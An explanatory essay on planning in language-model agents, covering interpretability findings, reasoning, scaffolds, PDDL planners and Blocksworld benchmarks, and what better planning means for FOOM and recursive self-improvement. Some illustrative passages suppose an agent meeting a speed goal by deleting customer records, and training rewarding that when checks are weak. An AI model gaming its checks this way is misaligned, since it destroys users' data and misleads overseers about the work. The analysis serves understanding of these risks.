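# Planning in language-model agents and the prospect of a sudden AI takeoff

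## What planning, language-model agents and FOOM mean

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses one action after another to pursue a goal. People use these agents to repair software, search the web and book travel, and AI companies use them for parts of their own research. How far an agent gets on a long job depends a good deal on planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by considering what they will lead to. AI research is also a long job, so better planning is relevant to FOOM, an old idea that AI could start improving itself and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time.

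Most of the vocabulary is easier to understand with a small example. Suppose a shop's program for printing a sales summary used to take five seconds and now takes four minutes. The owner asks an agent to find out why and fix it.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model extends a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A page-long answer takes many hundreds of these steps.

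The ability comes from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model on a very large set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when its predictions are wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) attributes agents' weakness on long tasks to training on next-token prediction. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a reward for finishing a task also strengthens the early steps that made finishing possible.

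A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and answers "coffee bean". The extra steps use computing power each time the model runs, and they can be repetitive or unproductive.

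By itself, either kind of model can suggest likely causes of the shop owner's slow program, but it can't open the program to check. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a bare model answers one prompt and stops, with no loop and no memory between calls. The scaffold is ordinary software that supplies both. It sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model returns a request, such as to run the sales program and time it. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit.

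(Usage varies here. Hugging Face separates the "scaffolding", meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and memory, from the "harness", which runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the company that makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms, and "scaffold" can safely cover both.)

An agent is a model plus a scaffold, so any test of an agent measures the two together. The same model can do better or worse with different tools or a different way of keeping its record.

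### What a planning problem is

Planning research is much older than language models and defines planning exactly. In the notation of *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), a planning problem consists of a domain description, a start state and a goal. The domain description gives the variables that make up the state of the world and the available actions. Each action has a name, preconditions and effects. An agent can take an action only in a state where its preconditions hold, and the action changes only the variables listed in its effects. A plan is a sequence of actions $(a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that turns the start state into one where the goal holds.

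For the sales program this comes to roughly the following:

- **Start state:** the code as it stands, a run that takes four minutes, cause unknown.
- **Actions:** read a file, edit it, run the tests, or run a profiler, a tool that records how long each part of a program takes. The profiler has a precondition: the program must run at all.
- **Goal:** the summary appears within ten seconds and shows the same figures as before.
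- **Constraints:** leave the customer records alone.

A plan can reach its goal and still be wrong because it breaks a constraint. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) adds constraints to standard puzzles, for example by forbidding one action on a particular pair of objects. The goal stays the same, but any solution that uses the forbidden step is now wrong. An agent that speeds up the summary by deleting old customers fails in the same way.

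Classical planning, the oldest and best-understood branch of the field, makes strong assumptions. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) lists them: nothing changes except through the agent's actions, every action has a predictable outcome, the agent can see the whole state, and states come in distinct steps. The shop's problem breaks the third assumption, because the agent doesn't know where the four minutes go. A sensible plan therefore has to include actions taken only to gather information, and the agent may have to revise the rest of the plan once it has the answer. Agents can write a full plan and then carry it out, or they can plan one step, observe and replan, an alternative described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026).

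### What planning is not

An agent can fix the sales program without much planning, or fail to fix it despite planning well. Planning is also distinct from three things that often accompany it.

The first is knowledge. A model may have learned in training that a program finds an entry faster in an indexed table than by reading a list from the top. That fact helps a planner, but it doesn't determine what to do first in this program.

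A recipe goes further because it contains a sequence of steps. "Run the profiler, find the slowest function, store its results so the program doesn't compute them twice" is decent advice for many slow programs, and a model that has seen it thousands of times can reproduce it. Developers also write such sequences down for agents. Hugging Face describes "skills", reusable packages that might have an agent investigate a bug, form a hypothesis and write a fix. The difference between following a recipe and planning shows when the recipe doesn't fit the problem. If the sales figures change every minute, stored results will be out of date and the program will print the wrong summary. An agent that considers the consequences of storing results can foresee this. An observer usually can't tell from a single success whether the agent planned or remembered, so researchers like to test planning on unfamiliar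 problems.

Execution is carrying out the steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order. Their experiment removed the need for planning by giving models a list of words with a number attached to each, telling them which word to look up at every turn, and asking for a running total. The models had all the knowledge and the whole plan, but when they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, the best of the open models in the main test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Reasoning models lasted far longer. An agent working on the sales program could likewise reach the right diagnosis and then edit the wrong file.

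*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that agents also fail in the opposite way, by faithfully executing a bad plan. So a failed task doesn't by itself show that an agent plans badly.

Whether step-by-step reasoning counts as planning is also disputed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that it doesn't. They say a reasoning model picks whichever next step looks best at the moment, whereas planning lets later consequences change the first choice. For example, an agent that opens the sales program and finds a clumsy loop on the first screen might rewrite it because that looks like progress. But if the program spends nearly all its four minutes waiting for a database, the rewrite gains almost nothing. An agent that had considered what it would learn from each first move would have started with the profiler. The distinction is a good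 one, but equating all reasoning with the short-sighted kind seems too strong, since a chain of thought can include a comparison of what different actions would lead to. Whether it does should be tested for each model.

### Takeoff and FOOM

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The term doesn't specify a speed, and people who call a takeoff "fast" often mean different things. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several dozen definitions from six decades of writing. One of the best known comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

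FOOM is a much more extreme idea, a very fast takeoff that AI drives by improving itself. The word is associated with a debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley explain it as "hard" takeoff. Yudkowsky, who thought it likely, had weeks or hours in mind. His December 2008 post *what i think if not why* describes an AI that becomes able to improve itself, after which each improvement sets off the next until the AI is close to the limits of its hardware. The timescale was never quite fixed, though, and in the comments under that post he was willing to discuss a FOOM that took two years.

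Whether a FOOM would be local mattered more to that exchange. Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement *New report* distinguishes a local FOOM, which happens inside one project, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. The local version is the strongest form of the claim, because a single project would leave everyone else behind.

An AI that modifies itself doesn't automatically FOOM. Yudkowsky's own example was the self-optimising compiler. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run, and a good one also makes the program faster. It can translate its own code and so become faster itself. But translating itself a second time brings no further improvement, because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as before.

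The shop's agent doesn't even get that far, because a faster sales summary doesn't improve the agent. Suppose instead that the slow program is the code that trains AI models. Anthropic gives each new Claude model almost exactly this task. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In real use, faster training code would let a company train a better model on the same chips. Unlike the compiler, that model might find speed-ups in the second round that its predecessor missed.

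### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

This loop is what people have in mind when they talk about recursive self-improvement, or RSI. They disagree about how much of it has to be in place before the term applies. A research note from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, finds three main usages:

- **Any feedback from AI to AI progress.** An agent that makes training code a little faster already qualifies, even if an engineer assigned the task and checked the result.
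- **Feedback strong enough to accelerate progress.** The faster code has to lead to models that find further improvements at a growing rate.
- **Full autonomy.** AI does the whole job, including noticing that training is slow and deciding that this is the problem to work on.

RSI has been under way for some time in the first sense but hasn't happened in the third. Anthropic, which reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". The press uses the term in both senses. *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?* (Donevan, Detrow and Yu, 2026) describes models that develop better models without human involvement, while *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects the term with AI's growing capacity to write code unsupervised. The claim that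 RSI "has begun" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which sense is meant.

Writers also disagree about what "self" means in "recursive self-improvement". Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would keep the term for what Yudkowsky described in 2008, a single AI that understands and rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Today's models don't understand their own workings in this way. When they do AI research, they prepare data, adjust settings and build training tasks, much as human researchers do, and Lermen expects this loop to run more slowly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a wider definition, in which the loop can include many AI agents, human staff and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The wider definition has more historical support, since the mathematician I. J. Good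 wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines and did not require any of them to rewrite itself, but Lermen's distinction still matters for how fast AI would improve.

### Acceleration and explosion

Because of this confusion, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid RSI as a technical term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Holding these inputs fixed excludes acceleration that happens only because companies hire more people and buy more chips. In that case, progress would slow down again when the money ran out.

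Full autonomy and self-sustaining acceleration can come apart. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a laboratory run entirely by AI could still see its progress slow. In the other direction, acceleration could in principle begin while people still do part of the work, if the feedback is strong enough. (The exact condition is a matter of multiplying a few measurable quantities.)

"Intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase. He thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task, including machine design. Later writers have used the phrase loosely for any runaway improvement, and some recent ones use it to mean several years of AI progress happening in one. Cunningham and colleagues define it strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Suppose some measure of capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3,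 with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The periods add up to 24 months, so the measure reaches infinity at the end of the second year. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), progress also speeds up forever, but the sum of the periods has no limit, so the measure never reaches infinity and the growth doesn't meet the strict definition. No real machine reaches infinity, but a burst of acceleration that later ran into some limit could still be enormous.

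Both series start with a doubling that takes a full year, and during that year an observer would mostly see steady improvement. Agents have been getting better at planning in roughly the same way, handling somewhat longer or messier tasks over time. Could such gradual gains produce a sudden takeoff?

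## Where an agent's planning happens

Whether better planning could lead to a sudden AI takeoff depends partly on what is improving. An agent may plan better because its network computes further ahead before producing a word, because it writes out better reasoning, because engineers built a better scaffold around the same model, or because they connected it to a separate search program. Some of these improvements would help with AI research much more than others.

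### Inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, writes rhyming poems. Because a language model produces one token at a time, they expected it to improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

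To see what had happened in between, the team trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal computations in a more readable form. Its units, which they call features, each tend to respond to one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or a particular rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether the active features affected the output, the team intervened on the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, and the comparison using "like" disappeared from the middle of the line. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For instance, it continued a poem about grey clouds and rain with "And all the world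 is wet and green." This looks like real planning on a very small scale, because the choice of a final word changes the words that lead up to it. The team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method misses some plans.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used an even simpler test to see whether this kind of look-ahead grows with model size. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), the two smallest always predicted "a", and only the largest reliably produced "an". In a similar task about counting dogs, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer early enough to get the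 verb right, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which the model holds a target word in advance, from backward planning, in which that target shapes the words before it. Forward planning developed first. When writing rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen models could be steered toward a new rhyme, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

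Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report more evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had each model write the second line of a couplet, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill in the gap. Every model restored a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading to that rhyme. Larger models and models with extra training to follow instructions did better. The disagreement about couplets probably comes partly from the tests, since Maar and colleagues count any effect above chance as evidence of planning.

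In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from a network's internal state at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But when they swapped that state for one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of samples. The swap had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-70B, which continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line. Llama is more than twice Gemma's size, so size can't fully explain the difference. A network can therefore contain information about a coming rhyme without that information affecting what it writes.

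Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training also affects how much a model plans. During pre-training, the model always receives the correct next word, even after predicting a wrong one, so it never has to continue a sentence it planned badly. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output should put more pressure on it to plan. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits what happened with written reasoning.

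### Whether the architecture rules out planning

All of these models are feedforward networks, which means that information passes through a fixed series of layers once for each token, without looping back. The computer scientist Cal Newport, writing about GPT-4, concluded that language models therefore "can't perform true planning" however large they become. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that a model can't be working through hard problems properly, because it spends the same amount of computation on every token even though some problems need far more search than others.

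The argument does show that the depth of planning is limited, because a fixed number of layers can do only so much work and a long enough problem will require more. But it doesn't show that a model can't plan at all, and the rabbit poem is a small counterexample to that claim.

Chess provides a stronger example. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves in a single pass. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy, and the network's choice depended on that information. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines.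 Looking ahead doesn't guarantee a good move, since learned habits can override it, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes in a chess network. Leela is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, but it trained on chess alone, so it shows what the design permits, which may be well beyond what a chatbot learns.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) provides the most informative test for language models. It uses star-shaped maps, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model receives the list of connections and a destination at the tip of one branch, and must name the first stop on the route from the centre. All the first stops look alike, so the model can beat guessing only by tracing the connections between the centre and the destination. It must do this in a single pass, without writing anything down.

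Far larger models handle only a few more steps than small ones. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to handle three steps, and GPT-4o managed five after training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven with its written reasoning switched off and a few examples in the prompt.

However, the models seem to be limited more by learning the method than by carrying it out. Language models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step maps did no better than guessing, because they got credit only when the whole calculation was right. Models trained on shorter maps could solve some of these longer ones. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard problems searched at least 15 steps ahead in one pass. So the limit Xu's team measured isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

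This limit also matters less once a model can write out its steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step maps, the longest in the study, after just 20 training updates. A commenter on Newport's essay had made the general point that generating a text is a loop, even though generating a token is not, because each token goes back into the model as input for the next. The total computation can therefore grow with the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that written steps change the original prompt. That is true, but agents normally work this way. Their argument applies to what a model can plan between two tokens and is little guide to what an agent can plan.

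### In written reasoning

A chain of thought serves as scratch paper. Once the agent repairing the shop's sales program has written that a fix would make stored results go out of date, the next pass through the network can use that text to look for another fix.

On harder problems, models do seem to work out the answer through writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models' internal states as the models wrote out their reasoning. On simple tasks, early states could contain signs of the final answer. On tasks that combined several operations, the states didn't reliably contain the precise answer until the last one or two steps.

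Reinforcement learning improves a model's chains of reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the basic method, which is to generate several attempts, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful reasoning more likely. For example, a model might make eight attempts to speed up a slow program, two of which pass the tests and finish in time. The training algorithm then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in those two attempts, including an early decision to run the profiler. No one has to label that decision as a good one. If profiling doesn't usually help, it will appear as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, and the effect should average out over thousands of problems.

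The outside signal can come from an exact checker, such as a test suite or a program that verifies proofs, or from another model trained to score answers. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) applies this training to planning, basing the reward on whether a program called VAL accepts the plan as valid. A weak checker is dangerous because if the tests for the sales program don't check the customer records, training will reward an agent that deletes half of them to save time.

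Developers can also give a trained model more computing time per task, by letting it write for longer or by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study of nine models, found that working step by step could help on every type of task it tested, including calendar planning and navigation. Unlike training, this extra computing has to be repeated for every task.

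A chain of thought isn't a transcript of what happened inside the network, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating it as one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Written steps may contribute nothing to the answer when the network could have reached it without them. They are much more likely to matter on a problem like a 20-step map, where the models Xu and colleagues tested fail without them.

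### In the scaffold

The most common agent loop is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model writes brief reasoning before requesting each action. With the sales program, the agent might plan to rewrite a clumsy loop in the code, find from the profiler that one database query takes nearly all of the time, and work on the query instead.

ReAct helps because the agent can replan with information it didn't have at the start, but nothing in the loop forces it to look beyond the next action. Kambhampati and colleagues found that ReAct-style prompting did little to improve planning in the models of early 2024. They argue that its reported successes came from tasks with a single goal, or from environments where a wrong step does little harm.

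Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, adds branching. The scaffold prompts the model to propose several possible next steps and rate each one, then develops the most promising and returns to an earlier branch if they fail. One test problem was the 24 puzzle, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 5, 5 and 5, the solution starts by dividing 1 by 5, which looks unpromising. Subtracting the resulting 0.2 from 5 gives 4.8, and multiplying that by the remaining 5 gives 24. A model that always takes the most attractive next step will miss this solution, but a search that keeps several branches open may find it.

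The 0.2 branch has a chance only if the ratings are good, since a poor evaluator will discard it at once. Kambhampati and colleagues are scathing about models as evaluators. They asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched, and then to criticise its own answers. The results got worse, because the model failed to recognise correct colourings when it produced them and moved on to wrong ones. More computing time lets the search explore more branches, but it doesn't fix the evaluator.

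On long jobs an agent also needs stored notes, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The agent can note in a file that storing results failed because they went out of date, and that it should try the database query next. When the scaffold later trims the record, the agent can reread the file instead of repeating the failed idea. The scaffold can also start a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own instructions and a clean record, to investigate the query or review a proposed fix.

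*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reviewer of this sort helps. Its agent solves planning puzzles by translating them into a formal language, and it can call a second model to review the resulting plan. The reviewer sees the task and the plan but not the agent's translation, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. In a puzzle with rings stacked on pegs, the plans often moved a ring that had another on top of it, and the reviewer could spot this. The agent solved 73 of 106 problems without the reviewer and 95 with it. Models in 2026 can evidently criticize plans usefully, at least when exact tools handle the formal checks.

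The same experiments show how much a scaffold depends on its model. With DeepSeek v4 Flash choosing freely among the tools, the agent solved those 95 problems, while a version that used the tools in a fixed order solved 60. Each setup ran only once and the two versions had unequal budgets, so the exact gap isn't very reliable. With Llama 4 Scout in the same scaffold, the agent solved none, mostly because the model couldn't write valid files or repair them.

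### In an outside program

The formal language in these experiments is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which spells out the actions, start state and goal of a classical planning problem. PDDLCoder goes from ordinary English to a plan roughly as follows:

1. The model writes one file that defines the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and another that gives the start state and goal.
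2. A checker looks for errors in the files and reports them, and the model makes corrections.
3. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
4. The reviewer compares the plan with the original description, and the model revises its files if something is wrong.

Laule and colleagues got working plans for 89.6% of the problems this way, compared with 74.5% when the same model reasoned in writing. The written reasoning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects. The classical planner can keep track of that many, and if the files are correct, its plan is certain to work.

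The files may be wrong, though. If the model leaves out the rule that a covered ring can't move, the planner will plan as if it can. Two older translation methods, which Laule and colleagues adapted for comparison, solved fewer than half of the problems and did worse than plain written reasoning. Most of their failures came before the search began, so a better search program wouldn't have helped them much.

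Kambhampati and colleagues prefer a different division of labour, which they call LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a complete plan, and outside critics test it. One critic might check that every action's preconditions hold, and another that the plan stays within a budget. Any problems they find are sent back to the model, which proposes new plans until one passes. Kambhampati and colleagues complain that other designs reduce language models to "glorified translators" and waste their broad, if unreliable, knowledge of how things are usually done.

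The loop can turn a weak planner into a useful one. If each proposal passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ proposals passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each proposal independently has a 12% chance of working, about GPT-4's average success rate in Kambhampati and colleagues' tests, ten proposals have a 72% chance of including a working plan. Real proposals aren't independent. Useful feedback makes later ones better, but a model that misunderstands the problem may produce the same bad plan ten times. The critics can only reject plans, so the loop fails if the model never proposes one that works.

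Many coding agents already work roughly this way, with a test suite as the critic. A checker built to catch bad plans can also help train a model that produces fewer of them. Kambhampati and colleagues note that plans which pass the critics make good training data, and the experiments that use VAL's verdict as a reward do something very similar.

### Whether a model that calls a planner is planning

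Kambhampati and colleagues would say that a model that relies on an outside program to check its plans isn't itself planning. In their view, the model supplies guesses and background knowledge, but only the outside program can guarantee that a plan works. Using the program doesn't make the model itself any better at planning.

One can argue that an agent plans even when a separate program does the search, because the agent as a whole considers what different sequences of actions would lead to and chooses one that reaches the goal. Most people would say that an engineer who uses scheduling software is still planning the project. The language model also decides what belongs in the formal description of the problem and whether the program's answer makes sense. Even Newport, who denied that language models could plan, accepted that a combination of a language model and a planning program might.

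The second answer is more useful for predicting what an agent can do on a given task, because users get the whole system. But which part does the planning matters a lot for predicting how well that planning will carry over to other work. A classical planner needs to know the effects of every action in advance. Researchers usually run an experiment because nobody knows what it will show, so they have no complete list of effects to give the planner. Better translation into PDDL is therefore weak evidence that AI will get better at planning research, and improvements in a model's own reasoning are considerably stronger evidence.

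## Writing a correct plan in advance: tests with formal puzzles

Researchers can isolate a model's own planning by giving it the complete rules of a puzzle and asking for the whole plan at once, with no feedback and no tools such as a classical planner. A program can then check the plan exactly. Language models did badly on such tests for years. By 2026 the best of them could solve about as many hard puzzles as programs built for planning, although models still make some basic mistakes.

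### Four blocks and a checker

Blocksworld, the most widely used of these puzzles, consists of labelled blocks, a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. When the hand is empty, it can pick up an uncovered block from the table or unstack one from another block. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on any other uncovered block.

Suppose that C is on A, while A, B and D are on the table. The goal is a single tower with A on B, B on C and C on D. Six actions are enough:

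| Step | Action | What must be true first | The same action in "Mystery" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and uncovered, hand empty | Feast C, A |
| 2 | Stack C on D | Hand holds C, D uncovered | Overcome C, D |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and uncovered, hand empty | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C uncovered | Overcome B, C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table and uncovered, hand empty | Attack A |
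| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B uncovered | Overcome A, B |

A good planner foresees that B must go onto C before A goes onto B, so it builds the tower from the bottom. Putting A on B as soon as A is free would meet part of the goal, but A would have to come off again before B could be moved. Four blocks have only 73 possible arrangements, few enough for a patient person to work through, while ten blocks have almost 59 million.

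Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The checker keeps a list of everything that is currently true, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Before each action, it checks that the action's preconditions are on the list. If one is missing, it rejects the plan. For example, a plan that began by picking up A would fail immediately, because C is on A. Otherwise, it updates the list to reflect the action. After the last action, it compares the list with the goal. The checker accepts any plan that works, even one with needless detours, so testing whether a plan is the shortest possible takes a separate calculation.

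The web has many Blocksworld examples, so a model might solve the four-block problem from memory. To make that harder, researchers use Mystery Blocksworld, which changes only the names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives one set of substitutions, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "on top of" becomes "craves" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". "C is on top of A" therefore becomes "C craves A". The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which treats every name as an arbitrary label.

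### PlanBench, 2022 to 2024

PlanBench made these puzzles a standard test for language models in 2022. Its developers kept giving new models the same 600 Blocksworld problems, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) describes progress over the next two years as surprisingly slow. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and the best standard model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6%. On the Mystery version, no standard model reached 5%, and most solved none unless the prompt included an example.

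OpenAI's first reasoning model changed this in September 2024. An early version, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The Mystery vocabulary had been public for two years, and Valmeekam and his co-authors worried that it might have entered the training data, so they replaced it with random strings of characters. o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems.

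The model did much worse on longer plans. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which took at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6% even with the ordinary names, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Fast Downward, the classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. The model took 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem, and its plans were not guaranteed to work.

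### Retrieving plans or constructing them

Kambhampati attributes the early failures to standard language models doing "approximate retrieval". On this view, a model given a planning problem produces something like the plans in its training data, with the new names filled in. The result is often right when the puzzle is small and familiar. But the model hasn't worked out what each action would do, so changing the wording is enough to make it fail.

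The best evidence for this came from a test in which Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full list of corresponding names in the prompt. Standard models are good at translation, so a model that could plan should have been able to turn the Mystery problem into ordinary Blocksworld, solve it and translate the answer back. GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* describes an even clearer case, in which a language model trained to write plans scored 0% on the renamed problems. It tended to keep using the block-moving actions from its training instead of the new vocabulary.

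A drop after renaming is weaker evidence by itself, because the new words also make the rules harder to understand. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by renaming a growing share of Blocksworld's terms while keeping every problem and every shortest plan the same. The model tested produced valid plans for 67.5% of problems with the original names and 40% with everything renamed. Most of the additional failures came from badly formed actions or actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Familiar words clearly help a model apply the rules, but they would help a person too, so the drop doesn't show that the model can't plan.

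Reasoning models have made the retrieval view much harder to defend. Valmeekam and colleagues themselves called o1 an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to the retrievers before it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares GPT-4.1, a standard model that wrote out brief steps, with QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% on plain Blocksworld to 18% on a Mystery version. QwQ-32B did well on both, but it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before solving a Mystery problem. A model might need that much writing to get used to a strange vocabulary and then try out moves, but it shouldn't need it for simple recall.

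### Language models against classical planners

The PlanBench puzzles are too small to show how far this ability goes. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks of the kind used in the 2023 International Planning Competition, 45 for each of eight puzzles. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some tasks had plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model got one attempt at each task, without tools, and the VAL program checked whether its plan worked. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

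GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, one more than LAMA, a well-known classical planner that searches for any valid plan, not necessarily the best one. When the team updated the comparison in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's category for such planners. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 had solved 20.

The team also replaced every name with a random string. Next to the PlanBench results, the effect of renaming has become much smaller:

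| Model | Puzzles | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with new names | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 small Blocksworld problems | 376 | 5 (Mystery words) | 1% |
| o1-preview | The same 600 | 587 | 224 (random strings) | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 360 large tasks of eight kinds | 205 | 152 (random strings) | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same 360 | 245 | 231 (random strings) | 94% |

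The two sets of puzzles are very different, so the last column doesn't show a precise trend. But the later models kept more of their performance on much larger problems, which is the opposite of what one would expect from retrieval.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised four of the renamed puzzles from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, but never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have done far worse on the puzzles it didn't recognise. But renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved on those puzzles only from 141 to 134, compared with a drop from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it did recognise. This is probably the strongest evidence that a language model can construct plans.

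These results don't refute a weaker version of the retrieval view, that a model may remember a general method rather than a particular plan and carry out that method on a new problem. For Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch. This always works, but it would take eight actions on the four-block problem instead of six. Corrêa and colleagues also found that language models did best on puzzles with repetitive action patterns. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

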